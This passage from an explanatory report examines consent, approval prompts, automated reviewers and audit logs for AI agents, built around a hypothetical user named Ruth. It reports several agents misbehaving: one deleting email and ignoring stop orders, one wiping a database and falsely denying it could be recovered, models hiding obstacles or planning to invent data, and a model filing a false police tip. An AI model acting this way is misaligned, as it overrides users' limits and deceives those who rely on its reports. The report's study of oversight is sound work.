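| Decline button highlighted | 61.8% | 1.0% |
| Consequence banner | 24.6% | 2.8% |

The first row is a hard case, since an agent that finds no way to decline may have to choose between the instruction and the task. The other rows are more troubling, because tricks that website designers developed for people also worked on models. Obedience also varied widely. When ordered to deny, GPT-4o-mini still accepted in 46.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 1.8%. Newer models have replaced all six, so the exact rates are out of date.

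Finished products varied more. Ukani and colleagues sent eight browser agents to a test shop, where a cookie dialog left the page visible, covered it, or hid the prices until the agent answered. Four of the eight accepted all cookies in at least one of these situations, mostly when they couldn't continue without answering. Perplexity's Comet blocked the dialogs, while Google's Project Mariner alerted the user. One version of Browser Use accepted every time because it came with a browser extension that does so automatically. Saito and colleagues also used Browser Use, but an extension can't fully explain their results, because they changed so much with the instructions.

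Accepting cookies matters less than agreeing to a contract, but the user's position is the same when an agent does either for her. The website receives a signal that she agreed, but she doesn't know that anyone asked. Kataiwa (2026), in *AIと共生するためのポストヒューマニズムデザイン*, a Japanese essay on living with AI, argues that this isn't consent even if the agent chooses what she would have chosen, because she took no part in the decision. Checking the choices afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because a user who reviews an agent's answers to dialogs on 100 websites might as well not have delegated the task.

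This seems too strict if she has decided the matter in advance. Someone who tells her agent to refuse all tracking has made a choice, and an agent that refuses is carrying it out. Kataiwa's own suggestion, that agents compare a site's policy with preferences the user has set, depends on such advance choices. The EDPB also accepts that people might consent through browser settings, if the settings separate the purposes and name the companies involved. In *The Privacy Guardian Agent*, Freiberger (2026) proposes an agent that answers routine requests from a user's profile, refers unclear or risky ones to the user and lets her review its reasoning. This might work for cookie requests, which are mostly alike. A profile is less likely to show whether Ruth would accept a hotel's cancellation terms.

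### People who agreed to nothing

Even perfect consent from Ruth would cover only data about her. The GDPR defines consent as a person's agreement to the use of data relating to him or her, and Ruth's mailbox holds a lot of data about other people. A client who emailed about a garden may have mentioned her divorce, her alarm code and the weeks when her house will be empty, and the assistant can read all of it. *PrivWeb* (2025), a study of privacy tools for web agents, describes the risk that agents working from screenshots could capture such details during an unrelated task and pass them to outside services.

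Ruth presumably does not need every correspondent's permission. People who write to a business expect an employee to see the message, and the GDPR recognises legal grounds besides consent. In her theory of privacy, Nissenbaum judges a flow of information by the expectations of the setting in which people shared it. Patients accept that a doctor will consult a specialist, but would be shocked if the doctor sold their records to a marketing company. By this reasoning, the assistant may use the client's message to arrange a visit, but mentioning the client's divorce to a plant supplier would breach her expectations, whatever Ruth agreed to.

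Ruth can't be relied on to catch such a breach. In Zhang, Guo and Li's 2024 study, *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, 300 Americans each wrote a message in one of six situations and then compared it with an agent's version. In two of the six, the agent revealed something about an outsider who had no chance to object: another job candidate's trauma, or the progress of a therapist's patient. Across all six, 48.0% of participants preferred the agent's message or liked both equally. The rate of harmful disclosure was 15.7% in people's own drafts. It would have risen to 38.4% if those who preferred the agent's version had sent it, and to 55.0% if those who liked both had sent it too. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose cases in which the agent had leaked, using models that are now old, so the figures don't show how often agents leak, but they do show that many users overlook a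 leak.

### Employees and powers of attorney

The best defence of Ruth's click is that people often give open-ended consent. A woman moving abroad signs a power of attorney that lets her brother sell her house. She doesn't know who will buy it or for how much. A shop owner hires a manager without listing the letters he will write. If people couldn't consent to acts that were still unknown, both arrangements would be invalid, and hardly anyone thinks they are.

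Medical ethics leaves some room for this too. Bioethicists usually dislike giving doctors open-ended authority, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is fairly easy to accept an arrangement in which the doctor decides until the patient asks to take back control. It also notes that most commercial deals don't require the seller to disclose everything relevant and check that the buyer understood. The medical standard may therefore be too demanding for an email tool. Ruth's consent isn't invalid just because she doesn't know everything the tool will do. But people who delegate to a brother or a manager normally have four safeguards, and she has only some of them.

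The arrangement has a defined purpose, so the brother may sell the house but not empty his sister's savings account, and a manager knows from his job and training what falls outside it. Ruth can state a purpose in her request, but her mailbox token doesn't contain one, so Gmail will accept an unrelated message. Marcus Tommy, co-founder of the security firm MALTO Cyber, tells ITPro that habit, training and a job description restrain a person with too much access, and that an agent has none of these. Some products come closer to a real limit by granting permissions for a single task or issuing a card that works once.

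A human representative also normally owes loyalty to the person he acts for, and she can sue him if he sells her house cheaply to a friend. Software can't owe anyone a duty, though its provider could owe one under a contract or a law. But a provider that earns fees from the shops has a conflict of interest that a human representative would normally have to disclose. Training a model to be helpful may make it behave loyally most of the time, but the training gives Ruth no claim against anyone when the model doesn't.

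The brother must be able to account for what he did, with receipts and an explanation. An agent could do this better than a person, because software can log every step automatically. But many products don't show users such a log, and a list of steps may not explain why the agent took them.

Ruth is in the strongest position when she wants to end the arrangement. She can cancel a token in a minute, without a notice period or an awkward conversation. But ITPro reports that some credentials keep working for hours after someone withdraws the permission behind them. Cancelling a token also doesn't delete data that has already been copied. The GDPR requires withdrawing consent to be as easy as giving it, and the EDPB faults a ticket seller that takes consent with a click but makes customers phone a call centre to withdraw it. An assistant that takes one click to connect and an afternoon to remove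 would fail for the same reason.

The comparison therefore supports some grants of access much better than others. An assistant that can spend $60 on one ticket resembles the brother with one house to sell, but an assistant in a browser with every account open resembles someone who has power over all her affairs, owes her no duty of loyalty and may keep no records. Few people would knowingly sign a document granting that much power on those terms.

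### A short test

Five questions can help to judge a particular consent:

1. Can the user say what the agent is for, and roughly the worst it could do with this access?
2. Could she have refused the parts she didn't need and still used the rest?
3. Does something other than the agent's own judgement keep it within the purpose she agreed to, and will she be asked again if that purpose grows?
4. Can she find out what it did, and end its access as easily as she gave it?
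5. Would the people whose information it handles expect this use?

The answers should be more convincing where more is at stake, just as a hospital asks for more before surgery than before a blood test. If Ruth lets an assistant sort her email labels, a rough yes to the first question is probably enough. The $60 ticket does well on all five questions, provided that the card issuer enforces the limit and she gets a receipt. Full mailbox access with an open browser fails the first question for most people and the third for nearly everyone. If Ruth grants that access, she has made a choice, but she hasn't given informed consent to what the agent then does. Whether she has to pay the bill is a separate legal question.

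## Approving and supervising while the agent works

Ruth can't foresee what the assistant will do with her mailbox, so it seems sensible to let her decide as it works. Many agents do this with permission prompts, which are requests to allow or deny a single action. Ruth can judge "Send this quote to Mrs Keller?" much better than a general permission to "send email on your behalf". But a prompt protects her only if she reads it, and in studies people often approved actions they should have refused.

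### Who decides, and when

Suppose the assistant wants to forward a supplier's invoice to Ruth's accountant. If Ruth approves each action, the assistant describes the action and waits for her answer. If she sets standing rules, she decides in advance which kinds of action to allow. For example, the assistant may send messages, must ask before spending money and may never delete anything. A third option is an automatic reviewer, a second model that checks each action before it runs and allows it, blocks it or refers it to Ruth.

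Ruth knows her accountant, but she is designing a garden and doesn't want to be interrupted. A rule interrupts her less, though she wrote it without this invoice in mind. The automated reviewer doesn't get tired, but it has to infer from her messages whether she would agree.

Most of the published evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which offers all three. Manual mode prompts the user for approval, bypass mode skips the prompts, and auto mode leaves most decisions to a reviewer. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), recent versions start in auto mode on every plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds that in October the company was about to make auto mode the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Auto mode would then reach people who use Claude for email and have never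 written code.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the reviewer worked at launch. The reviewer doesn't check file reads, searches, or edits inside the project folder, which a programmer can normally undo. Most other actions, such as operating system commands and web requests, first go through a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If that check flags an action, the model reasons about it at more length. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, which might persuade the reviewer to allow something dangerous, and the contents of files and web pages, where an outsider could have planted instructions. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the decision goes back to the user.

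On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, this reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far while trying to help. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, when one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed change to shared code, the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the code's history. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an early version with deliberately ambiguous requests. It let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, though they don't consider this rate comparable with Anthropic's.

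### What 1,053 testers approved

In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct comparison of people and its reviewer. It had hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it didn't run anything dangerous.

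Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate did not change. This decline is an example of approval fatigue, in which people who answer many prompts stop paying close attention to them. But fatigue can explain only part of the result, since even testers who had seen few prompts approved about five in six dangerous commands.

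In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of the proposed commands if 99% were harmless. Rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for changes, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean that the user found something dangerous. Still, people seem to consider the plan for a whole task but approve its individual steps with little scrutiny.

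If Ruth kept the reviewer on and also approved every action herself, she would probably block few actions that the reviewer allowed. Anthropic reports that testers blocked only six commands that the reviewer allowed, while the reviewer blocked 800 that testers approved.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
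| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the reviewer could stop a command, together they would have caught 943 of 1,053 (89.6%). The reviewer alone caught 937 (89.0%), so adding a person would have gained about half a percentage point. People caught 13.6% of the commands overall, so if their mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 it missed. They caught six, probably because some commands looked innocent to both. However, the combined figure comes from separate judgements of the same commands, and nobody tested how people behave when they know a reviewer is also checking.

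Anthropic was testing its own product days before making it the default, and it has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without interruption. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had no data of their own at risk. Someone protecting her own client list might well read more closely. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care than they normally would.

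Data from real use point in the same direction but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, a model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that a reviewer is better than constant confirmation. He notes that it still missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent evidence, especially on prompt injection. Anthropic had commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test three Claude models in auto mode, and none of 720 injection attempts succeeded. But even without a reviewer, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's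 latest models, so the models themselves probably account for most of the resistance.

Anthropic compared the reviewer with the way people typically approve prompts, so the comparison doesn't show that a careful person would do worse than the reviewer. The company still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In its earlier article, it conceded that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who examined every action.

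### A month of Ruth's approvals

These rates can give a rough idea of what each arrangement would mean for Ruth. The calculation is:

harmful actions that go through = actions × share that are harmful × (1 − share blocked)

Suppose her assistant takes 50 actions that need a decision each working day, or 1,000 in a month of 20 working days, and that 1% of them would do harm. Nobody has published a harm rate for personal assistants, and the blocking rates come from programming, so the table is useful mainly for comparing the arrangements.

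| Arrangement | Share blocked | Harmful actions that go through in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth approves each action | 13.6% | 8.6 |
| Automatic reviewer alone | 89.0% | 1.1 |
| Both | 89.6% | 1.0 |

If only one action in 1,000 were harmful, every number in the last column would be a tenth as large and the ranking would stay the same. The reviewer's result depends more on which estimate of its error rate is right. At the 17% miss rate from Anthropic's earlier test, the reviewer would let 1.7 of the ten harmful actions through. It would also wrongly block about four harmless actions a month.

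Approving everything also takes time. In an experiment with simulated household tasks, described below, people needed about eight seconds per prompt. At that speed, 1,000 prompts a month would take Ruth two hours and 12 minutes, not counting the time to return to what she was doing. If she did this as well as using the reviewer, she would catch one more harmful action roughly every 17 months, after nearly 40 hours of answering prompts. She would do better to spend a fraction of that time checking the few actions she couldn't undo, such as permanent deletions and large payments.

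### Why attention runs out

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents weaken the abilities people need to supervise them. Their position paper draws much of its evidence from older kinds of automation and from chatbots. One problem is that the user has two jobs. Ruth wants the garden plan finished, but she also has to foresee what might go wrong at each step. Each approval prompt interrupts her own work, and clicking "Allow" is the quickest way back to it.

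People also tend to accept an automated system's suggestions, and to agree with an answer more readily if they see it before forming their own. An approval prompt always presents the agent's choice first. Experience doesn't necessarily help. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers took shortcuts, such as assuming an agent would follow its plan.

Supervision may get worse over time because of what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a system does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less she knows about the situation when she has to step in. After three months of letting the assistant run her diary, Ruth may no longer remember what is in it. When she gets a prompt to approve moving the Hartley visit to the 14th, she has forgotten that the stone is due that day. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of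 a feedback loop, because providers commonly train models on human feedback. If a provider treated a careless approval as evidence that the action was right, the next model might propose more actions like it.

Asking for approval more often can therefore make people less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reaches this conclusion with a model of a reviewer who tires, using scored data on agents' actions but no human participants. Anthropic's rates can be used in an example. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a session, and the 20 riskiest include nine-tenths of the harmful ones. If Ruth reviews only those 20 and blocks 17% of the harmful actions among them, she stops about 15% of all the harmful actions. If she reviews all 100 and blocks 17% of the harmful actions in the first half and 5% in the second, she stops 11%, assuming the harmful actions are evenly spread. The advantage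 depends on software picking the right 20, and the software can make mistakes too.

Companies broadly agree that approval fatigue is a problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both called it a core vulnerability in a US government consultation, and that Microsoft argued for referring only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people. Google DeepMind's researchers expect attackers to exploit approval fatigue. An attacker could wear someone down with prompts, or have the agent present a harmful action with a harmless-looking summary.

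### Rules that mostly say "ask"

Standing rules could spare people much of this, since Ruth would think about deletion once, with a clear head, instead of 200 times. But programmers often make these rules very broad. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any program written in a common language such as Python to run, which is almost the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

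Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested rules with people more like Ruth. In August 2026, 113 American adults from outside the software industry followed an assistant through a simulated day of email, a trip to the airport and travel planning. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages to fill in details. Everyone saw the same plain description of each action, including any amount or recipient.

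One group approved or denied every action. A second group had an automatic reviewer, which allowed eight routine actions and referred the other ten to the participant. People in the third group first set their own rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each category, they chose whether the assistant could act without asking, had to ask first, or could never act. Actions outside these four categories ran automatically.

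The group that approved each action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, the group with the reviewer blocked 53.9%, and the group with its own rules blocked only about 40%. The gap between the first two groups is small enough to be chance. In this experiment the reviewer could only allow an action or refer it to a person, and it referred all seven cases of overreach, so people made all the refusals in that group.

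Rules did worse largely because most of them only postponed the decision. Of 140 rules, 114 (81%) were "ask", 16 were "never" and ten were "allow". When an "ask" rule led to a prompt, people usually approved the action. The table shows how often they approved each unrequested action. The last column counts only people whose rule was "ask", since nobody else saw a prompt.

| Unrequested action | Approval of each action | Automatic reviewer | Own rule said "ask" |
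|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The last column leaves out people who chose "never", so it makes the group look more permissive than it was. That can't explain the overall 40%, which includes everything that "never" rules blocked. In the third group, participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, so most didn't go ahead because of an "allow" rule. Yan can't tell why participants agreed so readily. Setting the rules may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk.

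The clearest case is private information, for which 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". They would have lost nothing by choosing "never", because none of the assigned tasks required the assistant to read bank transactions or private messages, but they set the rule before knowing that. The rules didn't reliably save time either, once Yan included the time spent setting them. People in all three groups felt similarly in control, so Ruth's sense of control isn't good evidence that an arrangement protects her.

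The group comparisons also need some caution because not everyone was assigned at random. After an initial random assignment, Yan recruited more participants for the rules group alone to bring it closer in size to the others. The final groups had 34, 44 and 35 members. Because the late recruits might have differed from the rest, Yan repeated the analysis with the original random sample. There, the rules group blocked 25.0 percentage points less overreach than the group approving each action, a slightly wider gap than before, but only 16 people in that sample had set rules. In the full sample, the difference between the rules group and the reviewer group was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

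Approvals in this study also may not always have been mistakes. If the assistant offers $12 travel insurance and Ruth wants it, her approval extends the task, and she has consented to that purchase more clearly than to most things the assistant does. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport, which is hardly reckless. Permanently deleting an old timesheet is harder to see as a sensible extension of the task.

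### Why blocking was so much higher in Yan's study

Lay people who approved each action in Yan's study blocked 59.6% of the overreach, while professional testers who did the same in Anthropic's study blocked only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The lay people had a much easier job and had to catch a different kind of action, so the difference doesn't mean that they are better supervisors.

Seven of the 18 actions in Yan's study were overreach, so participants saw one every two or three prompts and had good reason to keep looking. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command in a long run of normal ones. In many kinds of inspection work, from baggage screening to reading X-rays, people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, and overreach by a real assistant ought to be rare.

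The prompts also differed in how easy they were to judge. Almost anyone can see what is at stake in "Read your private messages", while a command to an operating system may look dangerous only to someone who works out what each part does. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts in a session of about 11 minutes, so they never reached the 50 after which Anthropic's testers blocked almost nothing. Yan also told them to decide as if they were "supervising a new assistant", whereas Anthropic's testers were busy with a coding task and didn't know that their approvals mattered.

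No experiment has separated these influences, so we don't know how much each contributed. If Ruth stopped harmful actions at Yan's rate of 59.6% for a whole month, about four of her ten assumed harmful actions would go through instead of nearly nine. She might manage that with a few clearly worded prompts a day. With 50 a day, nearly all of them harmless, her situation would be more like that of Anthropic's testers.

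### When the agent itself is misleading

A person who reads every prompt can still make mistakes if somebody has tampered with what the agent reads or remembers. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people used agents that simulated attacks had turned against them. Of those who saw only a general notice at the start, 8.6% noticed anything unusual, compared with 25.0% of those interrupted by an alert at the suspicious moment. Only 2.7% of the notice group and 17.2% of the alert group could say what was wrong. People with advanced technical expertise did no better than the others. Alerts helped most where checking was easy, as with a cover letter, and much less in an email task, where the share who noticed something rose from 9.3% to 15%. The paper gives two different sets of group sizes for the three kinds of warning it tested, so the exact differences between warnings deserve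 less weight than the low rates overall.

### An instruction that nothing enforced

Summer Yue, whose AI agent emptied much of her inbox in February 2026, supervised it more closely than most people would. She is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. She had tried the agent, OpenClaw, for weeks on a small test inbox. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had also removed every instruction she could find that told it to be proactive. She then used it on her real inbox, telling it "don't action until I tell you to".

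That sentence was part of the chat, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Everything the agent reads counts towards the limit, including the emails. When the window fills up, the software compresses the earlier text, a step called compaction. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger it, and by her account her instruction got lost in the process. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* compares the effect to saving a photograph at lower quality. The agent kept the aim of clearing out the inbox but not the condition attached to it.

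Yue noticed within minutes. Screenshots that Willison (2026) describes show her asking at 6:00 pm what the agent was doing, then writing "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands until she reached the Mac mini it was working on and ended its processes. Tom's Hardware reports that several commenters later told her OpenClaw has a built-in stop command, which works if the user sends only the word "stop". If so, her longer messages would have reached the model as ordinary text. A person watching her mail disappear can't be expected to remember the exact command.

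When she later asked whether it remembered her instruction, the agent replied "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. This isn't good evidence that the instruction had survived, because she had just repeated it in her question. The agent said it had trashed or archived hundreds of messages, so she could probably recover many of them. It also added a rule to its memory file requiring explicit approval before any bulk operation. Such a file survives compaction, but the model may still not follow the rule.

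An earlier case shows that instructions can also fail without compaction. Huang recounts how an investor building a database with Replit's coding agent wrote his key limits in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and then wrongly told him they couldn't be recovered.

Neither Yue nor the investor had a permission prompt that the agent couldn't skip. Each had asked a model to restrain itself, in the same kind of text as everything else it reads. If Yue had given the agent read-only access to her mailbox, the mail service would have refused every deletion, whatever happened to her instruction. Ending the processes worked because it also didn't depend on the model's cooperation. While away from her computer, she could have tried cancelling the agent's access in her mail account's settings.

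## Finding out afterwards what the agent did

Prompts, rules and automatic reviewers all let some harmful actions through, so sooner or later Ruth will have to work out what her assistant did. Suppose a client, Mrs Keller, phones to ask why her quote has changed from $4,800 to $4,200. Ruth didn't write the second quote. Before she answers, she needs to know where the lower figure came from, and whether she approved it on her phone between two site visits. Several companies each hold part of the evidence, and some of what she needs may not exist.

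### What a usable record contains

An action record is a log that someone can use to reconstruct what an agent did and what authority it had. Ruth's action record would need six parts to explain the Keller quote.

| Part of the record | What Ruth could learn from it | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | What she asked for, in her own words | The provider, in the chat history |
| Authority | Which permission, standing rule or approval covered the action | The service holds the permission, the provider the rules and approvals |
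| Action | What the agent did and when, including attempts that failed | The provider; the service sees only requests that reach it |
| Data touched | What the agent read, and where it passed the contents on | Mostly the provider |
| Result | What changed, such as a message sent or a file deleted | The service |
| Protection against alteration | Whether anyone could have edited the record since | Whoever stores the record |

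If the agent runs on Ruth's own computer, her device may hold many of the records the provider would otherwise keep. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list ten principles for managing agents, including auditability, and find that responsibility for them is similarly spread across developers, the organisations that deploy agents, cloud platforms and open-source projects.

Failed attempts can change the meaning of a later action. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe an office agent that tries to send an email, is stopped by a policy check, rewrites the text and gets a person's approval on the second try. If the log contains only the sent email, nobody can tell from it whether the agent sent the email without trouble or tried to get round the check. Current logs often omit errors, retries, approvals and handovers between agents.

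A full record also creates a privacy risk. A log that stores the text of every message the assistant read is a second copy of Ruth's mailbox, including her clients' alarm codes. Nian and colleagues suggest recording selectively or blacking out details, but they haven't shown that such a log would be good enough for an audit.

The records Ruth can get today depend on the product. In ChatGPT, she can reread the conversation, including any steps it displayed, and export her chats from the settings. Claude Code saves a transcript of each session on the user's computer, including the commands it ran and their output, and by default deletes it after 30 days. Gmail has a page showing the time, type and rough location of each recent access to the account, but it doesn't list the messages anyone opened. A user in the EU can also demand a copy of the personal data a company holds about her. The company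 normally has a month to comply, which is a long time to keep a client waiting.

A transcript kept for only 30 days could be gone before anyone has a reason to open it, because half of the agent incidents in Manifold's public record took at least 70 days to come to light. Gmail also permanently deletes messages in the trash after 30 days.

### When the log names only the user

Ruth checks the login history of her bookkeeping service and finds an entry for Thursday at 1:07 pm, from Chrome, in her home town. She can't tell whether it was her or her AI assistant. If the assistant works in her logged-in browser, it sends the same session cookie she would, from the same machine and internet connection. The service looks up whose session the cookie belongs to and logs that name. If the assistant logs in with her password, the service also logs her name, because it checks only that the password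 is correct.

A token leaves a better record, because the mailbox company issued it to a particular app and can log that the app asked to send a message. But Mrs Keller sees only Ruth's address, and the copy in the sent folder looks like the messages Ruth typed herself. The full technical header may show that software submitted the message, but mail programs hide it by default and few people would know to look there.

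If the agent works on a computer in the provider's cloud, the login history may show an unfamiliar city. That suggests that Ruth wasn't at the keyboard, but a login by a thief with her password would look the same. Because one entry can fit Ruth, her agent or an intruder, she can't show that she didn't do something, which matters most when a bank asks who made a payment. She also can't rule out a break-in, so she may have to change her passwords and warn her clients even if the agent only made a mistake.

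A human assistant would normally have her own login, so the history would show her name. If a service lets Ruth add a second user, the software can have its own login too, which removes most of the ambiguity about who did what. On other services, agent identifiers could also distinguish the software's actions from Ruth's, if the services recorded them.

### How far current systems fall short

Nian and colleagues derive five conditions, which they call dimensions of auditability, from the verdict an auditor should be able to give on an agent's action. The last column of the table below applies them to the Keller quote.

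| Dimension | Auditor's question | How Ruth's log could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | It shows that a message went out, but not the text |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It omits a first version that a check blocked |
| Policy checkability | Did the action follow the rules? | It has no field for Ruth's approval |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | It names the mail connector, but not the helper agent that chose the price |
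| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Someone could have edited it afterwards |

Policy checkability depends on which fields the log records. Suppose Ruth has a standing rule that the assistant must ask before it offers a discount. If the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from it whether the assistant broke the rule, however many entries it contains. The paper states this as a small theorem. A rule π needs a certain set of fields, and if even one of them is missing from every entry that bears on the rule, then π(log) = ⊥, or "undecidable". Nian and colleagues concede that this isn't a deep result, but in practice it means that whoever designs the log determines in advance which complaints it can be used to resolve.

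They grade the integrity of a record on four levels. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At the next, nobody can delete or reorder entries. The third level links them with hashes, short fingerprints that a program calculates from data:

fingerprint of entry n = hash(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

Editing an entry changes its fingerprint, which then no longer matches the entry that follows. At the top level, the system also signs the entries digitally, so that an outsider can verify the log without relying on the system that produced it. A signature shows only that nobody has altered the log since it was signed, so an entry that was false when the software recorded it would still pass the check.

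The evidence on existing systems is fairly indirect. Nian and colleagues scanned six prominent open-source agent projects with their own analysis tool, which produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model. The scan looked for security weaknesses rather than missing logs. They argue, plausibly, that a system with such basic weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, but Ruth can't learn from the scan how her assistant keeps its logs. Only 134 findings fell in the highest confidence tier, and the sample included no commercial products and some research code, such as Generative Agents, which simulates characters in a small town. The paper's comparison of earlier tools and frameworks is more relevant. None met all five conditions, and only two protected their records against tampering.

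Better logging seems to add little delay. Another of the group's tools sits between the model and whatever it controls, checks each call before it runs, and writes a signed and linked log entry. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 consecutive calls, so a month of 1,000 actions would take Ruth about eight seconds longer in total. The tool stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It recorded which program carried out an action more reliably than who had started the chain of actions, so its log could not fully show who was responsible.

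If no log survives, an auditor may still be able to recover some information about who wrote a text. Nian and colleagues describe a method that must be set up beforehand. It slightly shifts the word choices of several agents as they write a joint document, in patterns tied to secret keys. An auditor who has the keys can later estimate which agent wrote each passage. In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned between 81.8% and 86.7% of the tokens (the word fragments that models write in) to the right agent. In a harder test that removed all the agents' identifiers, this fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, compared with at most 4.2% for the other methods tested.

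This may help a company whose agents pass documents to one another. It wouldn't help Ruth much, because she has one assistant and wants to know why it wrote $4,200. The method can't recover a record of a payment or a deletion, and it can't check whether anyone approved the quote. All three sets of results come from the group's own tools, and no one has yet used those tools together to audit a working system from beginning to end.

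### Asking the agent

The quickest way for Ruth to find out what happened is to ask the assistant. Its answer will be fluent, but the model has no reliable internal memory of its work. It answers from the text still in its context window and any logs or files the software lets it open. If compaction has removed Tuesday morning's work from that text, the model may invent a plausible account of it.

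In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin. The agent admitted the deletion, but it also told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, wouldn't work. Both answers sounded equally sure, and he found out that the second was false only by trying a rollback, which recovered the data. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data permanently.

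An omission is harder to catch. *How we measure alignment* lists concealing or misrepresenting obstacles to finishing a task among the failures OpenAI tests for. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Additional instructions in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, substantially reduced these omissions. In Ruth's case, "I sent Mrs Keller the quote" could be true even if the assistant had been unable to open the current price list and had guessed the prices.

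An agent may also leave misleading notes for itself. On a long task, the software can have the model write a summary that a new instance uses to continue the work. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* (2026), a Romanian report on six incidents that OpenAI disclosed, describes summaries in which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote instructions for the next instance to hide mistakes. One agent that had failed to find some historical data proposed inventing plausible values and admitting this to the user only if asked.

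OpenAI detected this kind of behaviour in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored during GPT-5.6 Sol's training and in 0.27% during GPT-6 Astra's. Both figures come from training, so they don't give a rate for finished products. Ruth normally sees the final answer and not the summaries, so she should at least ask outright whether the assistant estimated or made up anything, because only a direct question would have revealed the truth in that case.

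An agent's explanation of its motives is weak evidence, even when it is candid. According to the Russian report *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), Anthropic warned in its own incident investigations that a model's explanations aren't enough to establish reliably why it acted. The assistant's account is useful mainly because it gives Ruth things to check, such as an email she can open.

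### The false tip in Philadelphia

Good records don't help until somebody reads them. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page, on a Philadelphia police website, was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. Claude submitted a tip that said, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". It had seen nobody, and *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the page didn't describe a suspect.

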